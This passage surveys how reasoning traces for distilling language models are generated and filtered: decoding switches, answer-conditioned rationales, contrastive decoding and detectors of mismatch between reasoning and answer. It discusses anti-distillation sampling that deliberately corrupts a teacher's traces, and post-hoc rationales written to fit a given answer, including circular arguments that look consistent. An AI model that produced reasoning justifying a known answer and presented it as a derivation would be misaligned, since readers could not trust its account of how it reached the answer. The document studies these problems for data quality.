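*ThinkRouter* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two kinds of reasoning. When the most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, the model picks a single token. Otherwise it receives a weighted average of several tokens' vectors. Thinking stops when the model produces an end-of-thinking token or a separate stopping rule forces one. The model then writes the answer with ordinary decoding.

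During a latent step, ThinkRouter records the most likely token only to check whether thinking has ended. A developer who saved those tokens as a reasoning trace would have text that differs from what the model used to reach its answer. That trace could contradict the final answer because of how it was recorded, even if the model's reasoning was sound.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it changes | Where the change stops | What the answer follows from |
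| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADS and fingerprinting | Choice of token | End of the output | Altered reasoning |
| DOGe | Teacher's final layer | End of the output | Altered reasoning |
| Style steering | Internal values | After a set number of tokens | Altered reasoning, perhaps with an unsteered ending |
| PART | Finished reasoning | Before the answer | Original reasoning |
| TARS | Finished trace | Spares the problem setup and final answer | Original reasoning |
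| Latent reasoning | Form of the reasoning steps | At the delimiter | Vectors, or a mix of vectors and tokens |

### How switching can raise the share of inconsistent traces

In a made-up example, a teacher writes 1,000 traces under an altered rule, and the reasoning in 400 of them leads to a wrong answer or to none. Assume for now that traces with sound reasoning always end in a correct answer. The repair rate is the share of the 400 that end in a correct answer anyway.

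| Repair rate | Sound traces kept | Inconsistent traces kept | Teacher's accuracy | Inconsistent share of kept traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 600 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 15% | 600 | 60 | 66% | 9% |
| 50% | 600 | 200 | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 600 | 320 | 92% | 35% |

If altered decoding also disrupts the answer, the teacher might repair only 15 percent of the bad traces. If switching raises that to 50 percent, the teacher's accuracy rises from 66 to 80 percent and the filtered dataset grows from 660 traces to 800. All 140 added traces are inconsistent and the same 600 are sound, so neither increase means that the data has improved.

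A repair rate of 50 percent is plausible. Phan and colleagues' distilled R1 models silently recovered from inserted errors in more than half of GSM8K cases, although the rate could be very different for reasoning that ADS has damaged. Running the same teacher on the same altered reasoning with and without switching would measure the effect directly.

Switching doesn't always raise the inconsistent share, because it can also rescue correct answers after sound reasoning, as in the $5,250 trace. Let w be the share of traces with bad reasoning, ρ the repair rate, and s the chance that sound reasoning gets a correct answer. Among the traces a correctness filter keeps, the ratio of inconsistent to consistent ones is

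(w / (1 − w)) · (ρ / s)

Switching doesn't change w, so the inconsistent share rises only if ρ grows by a larger factor than s. If ρ goes from 50 to 52 percent and s from 80 to 98 percent, for example, the share falls from 29 to 26 percent. An increase seems more likely when the altered rule is mild enough that sound reasoning nearly always gets a correct answer already, since s then has little room to grow.

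### Where the switch fails

The delimiter may never appear. At Hartman and colleagues' strong ADS setting, most traces ran to the token limit, though some had probably passed the delimiter by then. When a trace has no delimiter, the program can discard the trace, or insert a delimiter and let the teacher answer. Inserting one makes unfinished reasoning look like a complete trace, and a correctness filter will keep the trace if the answer is right. The beetle trace from ADS, with its unfinished multiplication and boxed 1080, seems to have come about this way.

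A delimiter can also appear too early or more than once. A teacher may write "before I give the final answer, I should check the total" in the middle of its reasoning. A program that ignores capitalization when searching for the delimiter would switch to ordinary decoding there and use it for the rest of the reasoning. The program can't wait for the last occurrence during generation, because there is no way to tell whether another will follow. A script that processes the finished text can use the last occurrence, but it would then mark the end of the reasoning at a different point from where the decoding program switched. Saving the position of the switch with each trace avoids this mismatch and adds one number per trace.

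Sometimes the reasoning already contains the answer. In one of the fingerprinted samples, the teacher boxes the correct weight of a care package, 16 pounds, before the closing tag, then starts the problem again after the tag and stops before finishing. If the program had switched at the tag, the altered rule would still have produced the boxed 16, and ordinary decoding would have written only the second attempt. If the boxed answer had been wrong, the teacher could have repeated or contradicted it after the tag. A contradiction would have left two stated answers in the trace, and the filter's result would have depended on which one the script read.

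Even when the switch happens in the right place, the damaged reasoning stays in the context. Ordinary decoding means that the teacher samples from p(a | x, r), and the r in that expression is still the altered text. Its accuracy under switching is therefore

∑ᵣ q(r | x) · p(correct | x, r)

which can be well below its ordinary accuracy. A teacher that trusts the damaged reasoning will repeat the wrong result, as in the trace about Tina's wages, though altered decoding was still on when the teacher wrote that answer. If the reasoning ends in a loop, the teacher may continue the loop. The "izio-Rpc" fragment in the painter trace could have come from ADS acting on the answer or from the nonsense just before it, and a run with switching would help to tell which.

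An operator could remove this influence by deleting the reasoning from the context before the teacher answers. The teacher would then sample its answer from p(a | x), which does not depend on the reasoning. If the problems with bad reasoning were no harder than the others, ρ and s would be equal, and 40 percent of the kept traces in the invented example would be inconsistent. Bad reasoning makes up the same share of the unfiltered data, so the correctness filter would not have reduced that share.

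## Reasoning written to fit a known answer

So far, the teacher has written its reasoning first and its answer second. Some data builders reverse the order. They show the teacher the reference answer a* and ask for reasoning that reaches it, so the teacher samples

r ~ p(r | x, a*)

They then train the student on r followed by a*, with only the problem x in the prompt. The student has to learn to write r from x alone, even though the teacher had access to the answer when it wrote r.

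### Why builders show the answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write short rationales for a set of questions. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. Progress eventually stopped because problems the model always got wrong produced no training examples. For those problems, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for a rationale again, a step they called "rationalization". They removed the mark before training.

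Stronger teachers also fail to solve some problems. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B 64 attempts at each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model never reached the right answer on about 13 percent of the hard problems. A correctness filter would leave the student with no examples of these problems.

Other builders have answers but no reasoning. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had biology questions whose only explanation was a placeholder such as "the correct option is X". They gave each question and its verified answer to a 235-billion-parameter model, asked it for a derivation, and had a program attach the verified answer at the end. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) covers the same situation for open-ended requests. It pairs 10,000 user queries with finished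 responses, has a model write reasoning for each pair, and measures how closely that reasoning is anchored to the response.

### Why these traces pass a correctness filter

If a program attaches the reference answer, the stated answer always matches it, so a correctness filter keeps every trace. If the teacher writes the answer, it only has to copy the reference answer from the prompt, and the filter removes the few traces where it doesn't. The reasoning could still imply a different answer, even though Ma and colleagues write that consistency holds "by construction", because the construction guarantees only that the stated answer is right.

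The filter is more useful when the teacher can't see the answer. By Bayes' rule, the reasoning that survives then follows the distribution

p(r | x) · p(a* | x, r) / p(a* | x)

so the filter favours reasoning from which the teacher is likely to reach a*. Once the answer is in the prompt, good and bad reasoning both end in a* almost every time, so the filter hardly changes the share of bad reasoning.

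Ma and colleagues tested how readily a teacher model follows an answer given in its prompt by replacing the correct answer with a random wrong option. The teacher, a small model, then wrote a full trace for each question. The traces ended on the wrong option they were given in 59.1 percent of 44 science questions and 62.5 percent of 40 biology questions. Ordinary mistakes would have led to that option about 13 or 14 percent of the time. The samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. In one case, where the correct answer was C and the prompt gave A, the teacher wrote that A was correct and that this ruled out the other three options.

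### Contrastive decoding towards an answer

A teacher that sees the answer may still write reasoning that doesn't support it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, read 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 37 percent didn't justify the answer. They changed the decoding rule to tie the rationale more closely to the answer, so SCOTT is an early case of altered decoding with the opposite aim from antidistillation sampling (ADS).

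Their rule runs the teacher twice at each step, once with the correct answer a* in the prompt and once with a′, which is either an empty string or a wrong answer. The contrastive score of a token t is

G(t) = log [ p(t | x, a*, r₍<t₎) / p(t | x, a′, r₍<t₎) ]

where r₍<t₎ is the rationale so far. The score is high for tokens that the correct answer makes more likely. The rule then picks the token with the highest value of

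log p(t | x, a*, r₍<t₎) + G(t)

In one of their examples, the question is whether Sam Harris worships Shiva, and the correct answer is no. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the teacher wrote that Harris is a Hindu, that Shiva is a Hindu god, and that Harris therefore does not worship Shiva. Those premises suggest that he does. With contrastive decoding, the teacher wrote that Harris is an atheist.

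The table uses invented probabilities for the words after "Sam Harris is" to show how the rule could make that change. It treats each phrase as one token.

| Next token | Prompt says no | Prompt has no answer | Prompt says yes | Total, against no answer | Total, against yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a Hindu | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | −1.03 | −1.32 |
| an atheist | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.80 | 0.59 |
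| a writer | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −1.36 | −1.36 |

Greedy decoding picks "a Hindu" from the first column of probabilities. For "an atheist", the contrast with "yes" gives G = log(0.30 / 0.05) = 1.79, and adding log 0.30 = −1.20 gives a total of 0.59. Both versions of the rule pick "an atheist", but contrasting with the wrong answer separates the candidates much more clearly than contrasting with the empty string.

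ADS, which came two years later, also adds a log ratio to the teacher's log-probability. SCOTT compares one model under two prompts, while ADS compares two copies of a proxy under the same prompt. Both can favor an unlikely token if the ratio is large enough. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 under the correct answer and 0.00001 under the wrong one would get a total of 2.3, higher than anything in the table. This seems to have done little harm in practice, since human raters judged 97 percent of the contrastive rationales grammatical, compared with 99 percent of the greedy ones.

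The raters found that 48 percent of greedy rationales supported the answer, compared with 58 percent of those generated by contrast with an empty string and 63 percent of those generated by contrast with a wrong answer. Agreement between raters was only fair. Wang and colleagues also measured how much a rationale helped a second model predict the answer. The contrastive rationales helped more than greedy or human-written ones on all four question sets.

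### Teaching the student to follow its reasoning

A student can also learn to go straight from the question to the answer and treat the rationale as decoration. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues had the teacher write a rationale r′ for a wrong answer a′. They gave the student the question and r′, and trained it to answer a′. The total loss was

L = − log p_θ(r, a* | x) − log p_θ(a′ | x, r′)

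The second term covers only the answer tokens, so the student doesn't learn to write misleading rationales. A keyword at the start of each example marks it as factual or counterfactual. The same question now appears with two different answers, so the question alone can no longer determine the answer.

The students were T5 models with 3 billion parameters, and the teacher was the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Contrastive rationales generally made the students' answers more consistent with their reasoning, and counterfactual training increased consistency further. Accuracy stayed about the same across the distillation methods. Students trained on human rationales scored slightly higher, but the answers of one such student mostly didn't depend on its rationales. Its score on a commonsense benchmark fell only 1.1 points when the researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in them. Larger students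 were more accurate but less consistent.

These results are a useful precedent, but the rationales were two or three sentences long, while current reasoning traces can be thousands of tokens long.

### A controlled test of showing the answer

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on traces written this way harms a student model. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. For each mathematics problem, the teacher wrote two "blind" traces from an ordinary prompt and two "leaked" traces from a prompt that gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept the first correct trace of each kind, used only the 935 problems that had both, and trained one student on each set with identical settings.

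Before training, the model scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500. The student trained on blind traces scored 95.1 percent, and the one trained on leaked traces scored 78.9 percent. The gap was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in each of three training runs.

| Benchmark | Blind | Leaked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.1% | 78.9% |
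| Minerva, graduate-level science and mathematics | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, olympiad mathematics | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+, code | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| HumanEval+, code | 72.8% | 63.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The code results come from a separate pair of students, trained on programs that had all passed their tests. The differences on multiple-choice questions are within noise. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which leaves a student less to derive.

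Leaked traces were shorter than blind ones, with a median of about 18,000 characters against 25,000. To check whether length mattered, the researchers cut each blind trace to the length of its leaked counterpart while keeping the correct answer. The student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0 percent, so length doesn't explain the loss.

The leaked prompt included both the answer and an instruction to aim for it. A further test kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. When the teacher was told to derive the result first and give the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7 percent, recovering almost three quarters of the loss. Two more neutral instructions raised the score to 93.7 and 94.3 percent. Most of the harm therefore came from the instruction to aim for the answer.

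### Why the leaked traces did harm

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher justifying the answer instead of searching for it. The student then learns a way of writing that it can't use at test time, when it has no answer to justify. The most visible symptom is that the correct answer appears early. It appeared in the first fifth of the thinking in 47.4 percent of leaked traces, compared with 26.6 percent of blind ones.

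They tested this by splitting the leaked traces. A student trained on the 438 traces with an early answer scored 64.2 percent, while one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2 percent. One group could have had easier problems, so they also trained students on the blind traces for the same two sets of problems. Those students scored 94.0 and 94.8 percent, which rules out the choice of problems as the main cause.

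Then they went back to the 438 traces and deleted the line that first states the answer, typically about 1.4 percent of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2 to 88.8 percent.

But an early answer can't be harmful in itself. Of the blind traces for those 438 problems, 48.9 percent also gave the answer in the first fifth, and the student trained on the blind traces did well. A teacher may solve a problem quickly and spend the rest of the trace checking. The damage probably comes from answers given without supporting reasoning before them, and a search for the answer's position can't distinguish these from answers the teacher worked out quickly.

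The leaked student also learned to give early answers, and did so more often than the blind student on new problems. Its outputs were longer, even though its training traces were shorter, and it reached the length limit before answering on 7.4 percent of problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the blind student. On problems where both finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

The loss varied widely by model, from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models, each trained on its own traces. It was larger for models whose early-answer rate rose more when they saw the answer, with a correlation of 0.96, though eight models are too few to estimate that figure precisely. For the 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, leaked traces raised accuracy from 79.6 to 82.4 percent, while blind traces raised it to 89.7 percent. A developer who tried only leaked traces would have seen an improvement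 and had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Problems the teacher can't solve alone

The teacher could solve all 935 problems without help, but a teacher is usually shown the answer only when it can't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried the STaR approach, adding leaked traces only for problems where the blind attempts had failed. The added problems didn't make up for the way the teacher had written the solutions, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.2 to 91.2 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 92.2 to 90.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter distillation.

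Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on ordinary traces from Qwen3-32B, then added traces that the teacher had written for hard problems with the answer available. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 58.9 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts. Even without their filter for shortcuts, the average works out to about 54.2 percent.

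Several differences could explain this. Their student started at 40.6 percent and had much more to learn than Qwen3-8B. They also introduced the harder traces in stages. For the hardest problems, they kept the opening of a failed attempt that the teacher had written without help, cut it just before the teacher's uncertainty rose sharply, and showed the teacher the answer only for the continuation. Together, the two papers suggest that answers can help with otherwise unsolvable problems but can do more harm to a strong student. An experiment that varied only the student's starting ability would test this.

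### Filters for leaked answers

The simplest filter removes traces that mention the supplied answer. In *RoboPIN*, a project on visual reasoning for robots, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave a model the question, the correct answer and the positions of objects, and asked it to explain how to derive the answer. They discarded traces with phrases such as "based on the provided answer". This removes text that a student model could never use, but it misses traces that rely on the answer without mentioning it. The team also discarded traces containing hesitations such as "wait", which may remove genuine searching as well as confusion.

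A builder can put the restriction in the prompt instead. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) gives the teacher the correct label for a yes-or-no question and forbids "yes", "no", "true", "false" and their synonyms in the explanation. This should prevent an early answer, but the teacher can still invent a fact to support the label it was given.

Filtering by where the answer appears also helps only partly. A student trained on the 497 leaked traces without an early answer still scored 8.6 points lower than one trained on the blind traces for the same problems.

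Zhang and colleagues look for sudden jumps. For each step s in a trace, they calculate

R = PPL(s) / (NLL(a*) + 0.01)

PPL(s) is the step's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher model gives the step a lower probability. NLL(a*) is the negative log-probability of the correct answer after that step, so it is near zero when the teacher gives that answer a probability near 1. An ordinary step with a perplexity of 1.5, after which the answer has a probability of 0.13, gets a ratio of about 0.7. A leap with a perplexity of 6, after which the answer has a probability of 0.98, gets about 200. The method ignores the last two steps, where a conclusion belongs, and drops the 20% of traces with the highest peak ratios.

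They had GPT-5.4 judge 30 traces from each source. Among the repaired traces for the hardest problems, it found invalid reasoning or a shortcut in 8 before filtering and 3 afterwards. It found the same faults in 17 of the rejected traces, so the filter had discarded 13 acceptable ones. The filter removes a fifth of the traces regardless of how many are bad, and it can miss a false argument that approaches the answer in small, predictable steps.

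*Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a long document and a question, but not the answer. A separate judge checks the teacher's output against a hidden answer and a list of requirements. If the trace fails, the teacher sees one requirement it missed and tries again. That requirement may reveal part of the answer, but much less than the full solution. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 9.06 percent before training, 12.85 percent after training on these traces, and 8.59 percent after training on traces from a teacher that saw the answer. The 0.47-point drop amounts to about nine tasks out of 1,899, so it is weak evidence of harm. The gain is more convincing, though it also reflects other changes to how the traces were written and selected.

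### Agreement without a derivation

A trace can support its stated answer without showing how to find it. Suppose a teacher sees that the answer to the painter problem is 1,200 and writes: "Noah made $1,200 this month. He sold twice as much as last month, so last month he made $600. Doubling $600 gives $1,200." Every statement is true, and the reasoning implies 1,200. But the trace never uses the prices or the number of paintings, and it derives the 600 from the final answer. A correctness filter and a consistency filter would both keep this trace.

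A student that copies this pattern doesn't know the total, so it has to start with a guess, and the lines that follow will seem to confirm it. A teacher that recalls the answer but still writes out the calculation from the prices does less harm, because the student can use that calculation on a new problem.

Contrastive decoding can produce a subtler mismatch between reasoning and answer. One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension. The contrastive rationale gives a recommended sodium intake of 2,400 milligrams a day and about 0.5 grams for a dozen pickles, then concludes that the pickles would not be good. Sodium is relevant to hypertension, and raters preferred this rationale to the greedy one, which was about calories. But 0.5 grams is 500 milligrams, well under the recommended intake, so the numbers don't support the conclusion.

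Changing the answer in the prompt shows that the painter trace is circular. If the prompt contains $960 instead, the same argument gives $480 for last month and doubles it back to $960, whereas a calculation from the prices would still give $1,200. The builder has to run this test while generating the data because it requires the teacher and the original prompt, which a finished dataset usually doesn't include.

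## Detecting a mismatch between reasoning and answer

A finished dataset usually includes the problems, the traces and an answer key, which is enough to look for inconsistent traces. A short script can compare the last result in the reasoning with the stated answer using almost no compute. A large language model can read every trace in full, but this takes much more compute. Every detector misses some inconsistent traces and wrongly flags some consistent ones.

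### Comparing the last result with the answer

The detector that takes the least compute needs only the trace and the position of the delimiter. A script searches backwards from the delimiter for a result, such as a boxed value, the value after a phrase like "the answer is", or the right-hand side of the last equation. It then finds the stated answer after the delimiter, converts both to a standard form and compares them. It reports a match, a mismatch or no result.

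If the cut comes just before the restart in the temperature version of the painter trace, the script finds 960 on one side and 1,200 on the other. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives another example a script could catch, in which a model derives X = −11 and then boxes 10.

The standard form matters because the same answer can look different in two places. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* has a set of rules for this, written for a model that marks answers. They ignore LaTeX formatting, commas, spaces and a trailing ".0", and they treat an exact value and its decimal as equal. Jia and colleagues also ignore missing units, and they replace an option letter with the text of that option when the prompt lists it. These invented pairs show what happens if a script simply drops all units:

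| End of the reasoning | Stated answer | Script's verdict | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,200 | 1200.0 | Match | Match |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Match | Match |
| 40 percent | C, where option C is 40 percent | Match | Match |
| 2 hours | 120 minutes | Mismatch | Match |
| 5 dollars | 5 cents | Match | Mismatch |

Most other errors come from picking the wrong number. Reasoning often ends with a check, such as "half of 1,200 is 600, which fits last month", and the script takes 600 as the conclusion and raises a false alarm. The script can also miss a real mismatch. If the reasoning stops at x − 2 = 8 and the stated answer is 8, the script matches the two 8s, although the reasoning implies 10.

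"No result" needs a separate rule because its meaning depends on the type of question. For an arithmetic problem, it is good evidence that the reasoning implies no answer, as in the painter trace about fiber and XML, but when the expected answer is a sentence, it may only mean that the script is unsuited to the question.

### Repetition, stray text and missing delimiters

Some defective traces can be detected without working out which answer the reasoning implies. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied models that write out their reasoning before driving a car or moving a robot arm. Before labelling any traces, they used fixed rules to remove those that were empty, too short, too long or repetitive, or that contained non-Latin script or malformed tokens. They reasoned that a failed generation contains no claim about the world for a judge to label as right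 or wrong.

The same rules would remove the antidistillation trace about beetles, which contains long runs of Chinese characters. They would also remove every valid trace written in Chinese, so a multilingual dataset needs a rule about changes of script within a trace. A missing delimiter is also worth flagging because it often means the teacher ran out of tokens and answer forcing supplied the final line.

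Surface rules can discard a lot of usable reasoning. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* reports surface measures and a judge's verdicts for the same 100 MATH problems, all of which the students had answered correctly. Among the traces of a student trained in the ordinary way, 79 continued after the final answer and 75 gave more than one distinct final answer. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, rated the reasoning invalid in only 20. So at least 55 traces had more than one distinct final answer but no reasoning error that the judge rated as serious. Cutting such a trace after its first final answer may be better than dropping it. These are students' traces, and a teacher's are probably tidier.

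The rules also miss fluent mistakes. Apart from a second "Final Answer" heading, the painter trace that concludes $960 looks normal.

### Perplexity against a judge

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a trace of n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · ∑ₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A model can compute a single perplexity score for a trace in one forward pass. Nonsense should have high perplexity, so a natural filter would drop the traces with the highest scores.

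Hartman and colleagues tested this on traces from antidistillation sampling (ADS). They measured the traces' perplexity with Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared it with that of ordinary traces. The table also gives their judge's overall ratings, out of 5.

| Traces | Perplexity ratio, MATH | Judge's rating, MATH | Perplexity ratio, GSM8K | Perplexity ratio, MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
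| Ordinary | 1.00 | 4.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ADS, λ = 0.08 | 1.02 | 4.44 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| ADS, λ = 0.11 | 1.07 | 4.01 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| ADS, λ = 0.14 | 1.06 | 3.57 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| ADS, λ = 0.18 | 1.02 | 2.97 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

On MATH, the perplexity ratio barely changed, while the judge's rating fell by almost 1.5 points. On GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, ADS traces had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, so a filter that dropped the traces with the highest perplexity would tend to keep them.

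Repetition probably explains why a damaged trace can have the same perplexity as an ordinary one. Once a text starts to loop, a language model can easily predict the next token, so the loop lowers the average loss per token, while the nonsense before the loop raises it. Suppose an ordinary trace has an average loss of 1.0 per token, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If half the tokens of a damaged trace belong to a loop with an average loss of 0.1, and the other half are nonsense with an average loss of 1.9, the overall average is also 1.0.

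Perplexity can also rise sharply for traces that read well. When Hartman and colleagues deleted up to five sentences from each finished MATH trace, the ratio rose to 1.24, yet the judge still rated the traces 4.34. By perplexity, they look worse than the strongest ADS traces, which the judge rated 2.97.

These figures are averages over many traces. Individual ADS traces may be far above or below normal, so a filter that flagged unusually low values as well as high ones could do better than expected from the table.

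The judge's ratings don't measure consistency either. If a well-written trace reaches $960 but the final answer is 1,200, the judge could take off a point for coherence and still rate the trace highly.

### Hiding the answer and continuing the reasoning

If the reasoning supports the answer, a second model should be able to get from one to the other. The cheaper way to test this doesn't require the second model to write anything. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), which describes a training method for models that answer questions about images, scores reasoning by the average probability of the reference answer's tokens:

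s(r) = (1/m) · ∑ₜ p(a*ₜ | x, r, a*₁, …, a*ₜ₋₁)

Here m is the number of tokens in the reference answer a*. After a correctness filter, every stated answer is equivalent to its reference answer, so a low score suggests that the reasoning doesn't support the stated answer.

The scoring model also sees the problem x, so it may give 1,200 a high probability regardless of the reasoning. Scoring the answer a second time without the reasoning would help separate the two influences. In a hypothetical example, the model gives 1,200 a probability of 0.50 from the painter problem alone. Sound reasoning might raise this to 0.98, reasoning that concludes $960 might lower it to 0.05, and unrelated text about fiber and XML might leave it near 0.50. The comparison works best with a model that can't easily solve the problem without the reasoning, because if the probability is already 0.99, even excellent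 reasoning can hardly raise it.

Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, wanted realistic wrong solutions by schoolchildren for testing tutoring software, and needed to check whether each solution led to the child's wrong answer. They masked the final answer, gave a second model the problem and the remaining work, and told it to continue without correcting any mistakes. If the model reached the child's answer, they counted the solution as forward-consistent.

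The study tested 11 models on 587 examples from MathDial, a dataset of tutoring conversations with simulated pupils. It also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to continue flawed work. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Pupil's wrong answer | Correct answer | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, instructions only | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with examples | 25.7% | 70.7% | 3.6% |
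| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort, with examples | 61.7% | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 repaired about 70 percent of the mistakes even though it was told to preserve them. The small model recovered the pupil's answer most often and repaired by far the fewest mistakes.

In a distillation dataset filtered for correctness, every stated answer is right, so a repair makes an inconsistent trace look consistent. A repair had the opposite effect on the pupils' solutions, because their answers were all wrong. A capable model given the reasoning that concludes $960 may notice the swapped paintings, continue to $1,200 and so agree with the stated answer. The detector then misses the trace because it has made the same hidden repair that the teacher may have made.

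At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would miss about 70 percent of the traces whose reasoning leads to a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model would miss only about 5 percent, because an answer in the "neither" column also differs from the stated one. The test contained only flawed work, so it is harder to estimate how many good traces the fine-tuned model would flag. If it also reached some other answer in a quarter of sound solutions, it would raise too many false alarms to be useful as the only filter.

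Reasoning that doesn't imply any answer is also a problem, because the second model can ignore it and solve the problem from the question. Hiding the question prevents this only if the reasoning doesn't repeat the question's numbers.

Ikram and colleagues then ran the fine-tuned model on 26,584 solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 had written to fit known wrong answers. A judge gave 67.3 percent of them the top score for realism, but only 42.9 percent were forward-consistent. They conclude that a plausible solution often fails to lead to its answer. Part of the gap probably comes from errors by the fine-tuned model, which had recovered only 70.2 percent of answers from the MathDial pupils' work. If it was equally reliable here and never matched an answer by luck, about 61 percent of the solutions led to their answers.

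The judge could also catch a fault that the continuation test may miss. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The generated solution correctly finds that the package held 10, then subtracts 6 without justification to reach the required 4. This pattern is labeled "correct-then-fudge" in the judge's rubric and gets the lowest score. The continuation test may miss it if the mask covers only a separate answer line, because "10 − 6 = 4" stays in the text and the second model can copy the 4.

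### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one to score the responses of vision-language models. The premise contains the question and the reasoning, and the hypothesis is "The final answer is" followed by the stated answer. They had GPT-5 label the traces, assembled about 90,000 examples, and used 80 percent of them to fine-tune ModernBERT, a small text classifier. The classifier costs much less to run than GPT-5, so they could practically score every response during reinforcement learning.

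Including the question in the premise causes a problem for text-only mathematics. The prices and quantities in the painter problem already imply 1,200, so the premise entails the right answer even if the reasoning concludes $960. Taken literally, this test would pass every correct answer to a self-contained problem. This matters less in practice because the training labels push the classifier towards comparing the reasoning with the answer, and a small classifier may not be able to do the arithmetic. It also matters less for questions about images, where the text of the question rarely settles the answer. Leaving the question out would be safer for text-only data, though short reasoning can be hard to follow without it.

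ModernBERT reads at most 8,192 tokens, so longer traces have to be cut, and cutting the end removes the conclusion. The classifier can also reproduce GPT-5's labelling errors. It was trained on the outputs of Qwen vision models, which may be very different from the text of a damaged ADS trace.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, use entailment in a different way. Their system, RACE, looks for false factual answers by sampling several responses to the same question. A small model first extracts the steps that lead to the main answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

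- the estimated probability that the extracted steps contradict the reasoning in the other samples
- the variation among the sampled answers
- a model's uncertainty about those answers after it reads the extracted steps
- the share of entities, such as names, that appear in the full reasoning but not in the extracted steps

The extraction could hide the mismatch a data builder wants to find. The small model is given the answer and extracts steps that support it, so in the painter trace it might keep the calculation that gives 1,200 and drop the one that gives $960. The fourth score is meant to catch discarded material, but it may miss this omission because both calculations mention the same painter and paintings. RACE also needs new samples from the teacher, which a finished dataset can't provide.

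### What judges look for

A language-model judge reads the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and grades them against a written rubric. This is usually the most expensive method per trace, but it can handle the checks and unfinished steps that cause errors in a script, if the rubric covers the fault being checked for.

Cao and colleagues used a narrow rubric to label data for their classifier. GPT-5 extracts the reasoning's conclusion and the stated answer, then decides whether they mean the same thing. It answers "Yes" or "No", or "None" if either is missing. Both "No" and "None" count as inconsistent.

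*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* uses a broader rubric. The judge rates self-consistency from 1 to 10, where a score of 4 or less means a clear contradiction. It also flags any trace that reaches the correct answer despite a substantive mathematical or logical error. Repetition and wordiness alone don't qualify. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the judge flagged 26 of 100 correct-answer traces from the ordinarily trained student, compared with the 20 on MATH.

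Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used two rubrics to build ether0, a model that answers with molecules written as strings of characters. With one, a Gemini model labelled a DeepSeek-R1 trace "GOOD" if the reasoning was complete and relevant and justified the answer without assuming it, and "BAD" otherwise. This removed only a few examples, which could mean either that few traces were bad or that the judge was lenient.

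The judge rated later traces, which came from specialised versions of ether0, as "GREAT", "ALRIGHT" or "BAD". It was told to consider typos, formatting and relevance, but not to compare molecules in the reasoning with the one in the answer. A trace could therefore pass even if its reasoning settled on one molecule and its answer gave another. Chemistry software could make that comparison more reliably than a language model.

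The next table shows how each rubric would probably treat three traces for the painter problem. The circular trace starts from 1,200, halves it, then doubles the result.

| Rubric | Concludes 960, states 1,200 | Fiber and XML, states 1,200 | Circular argument for 1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
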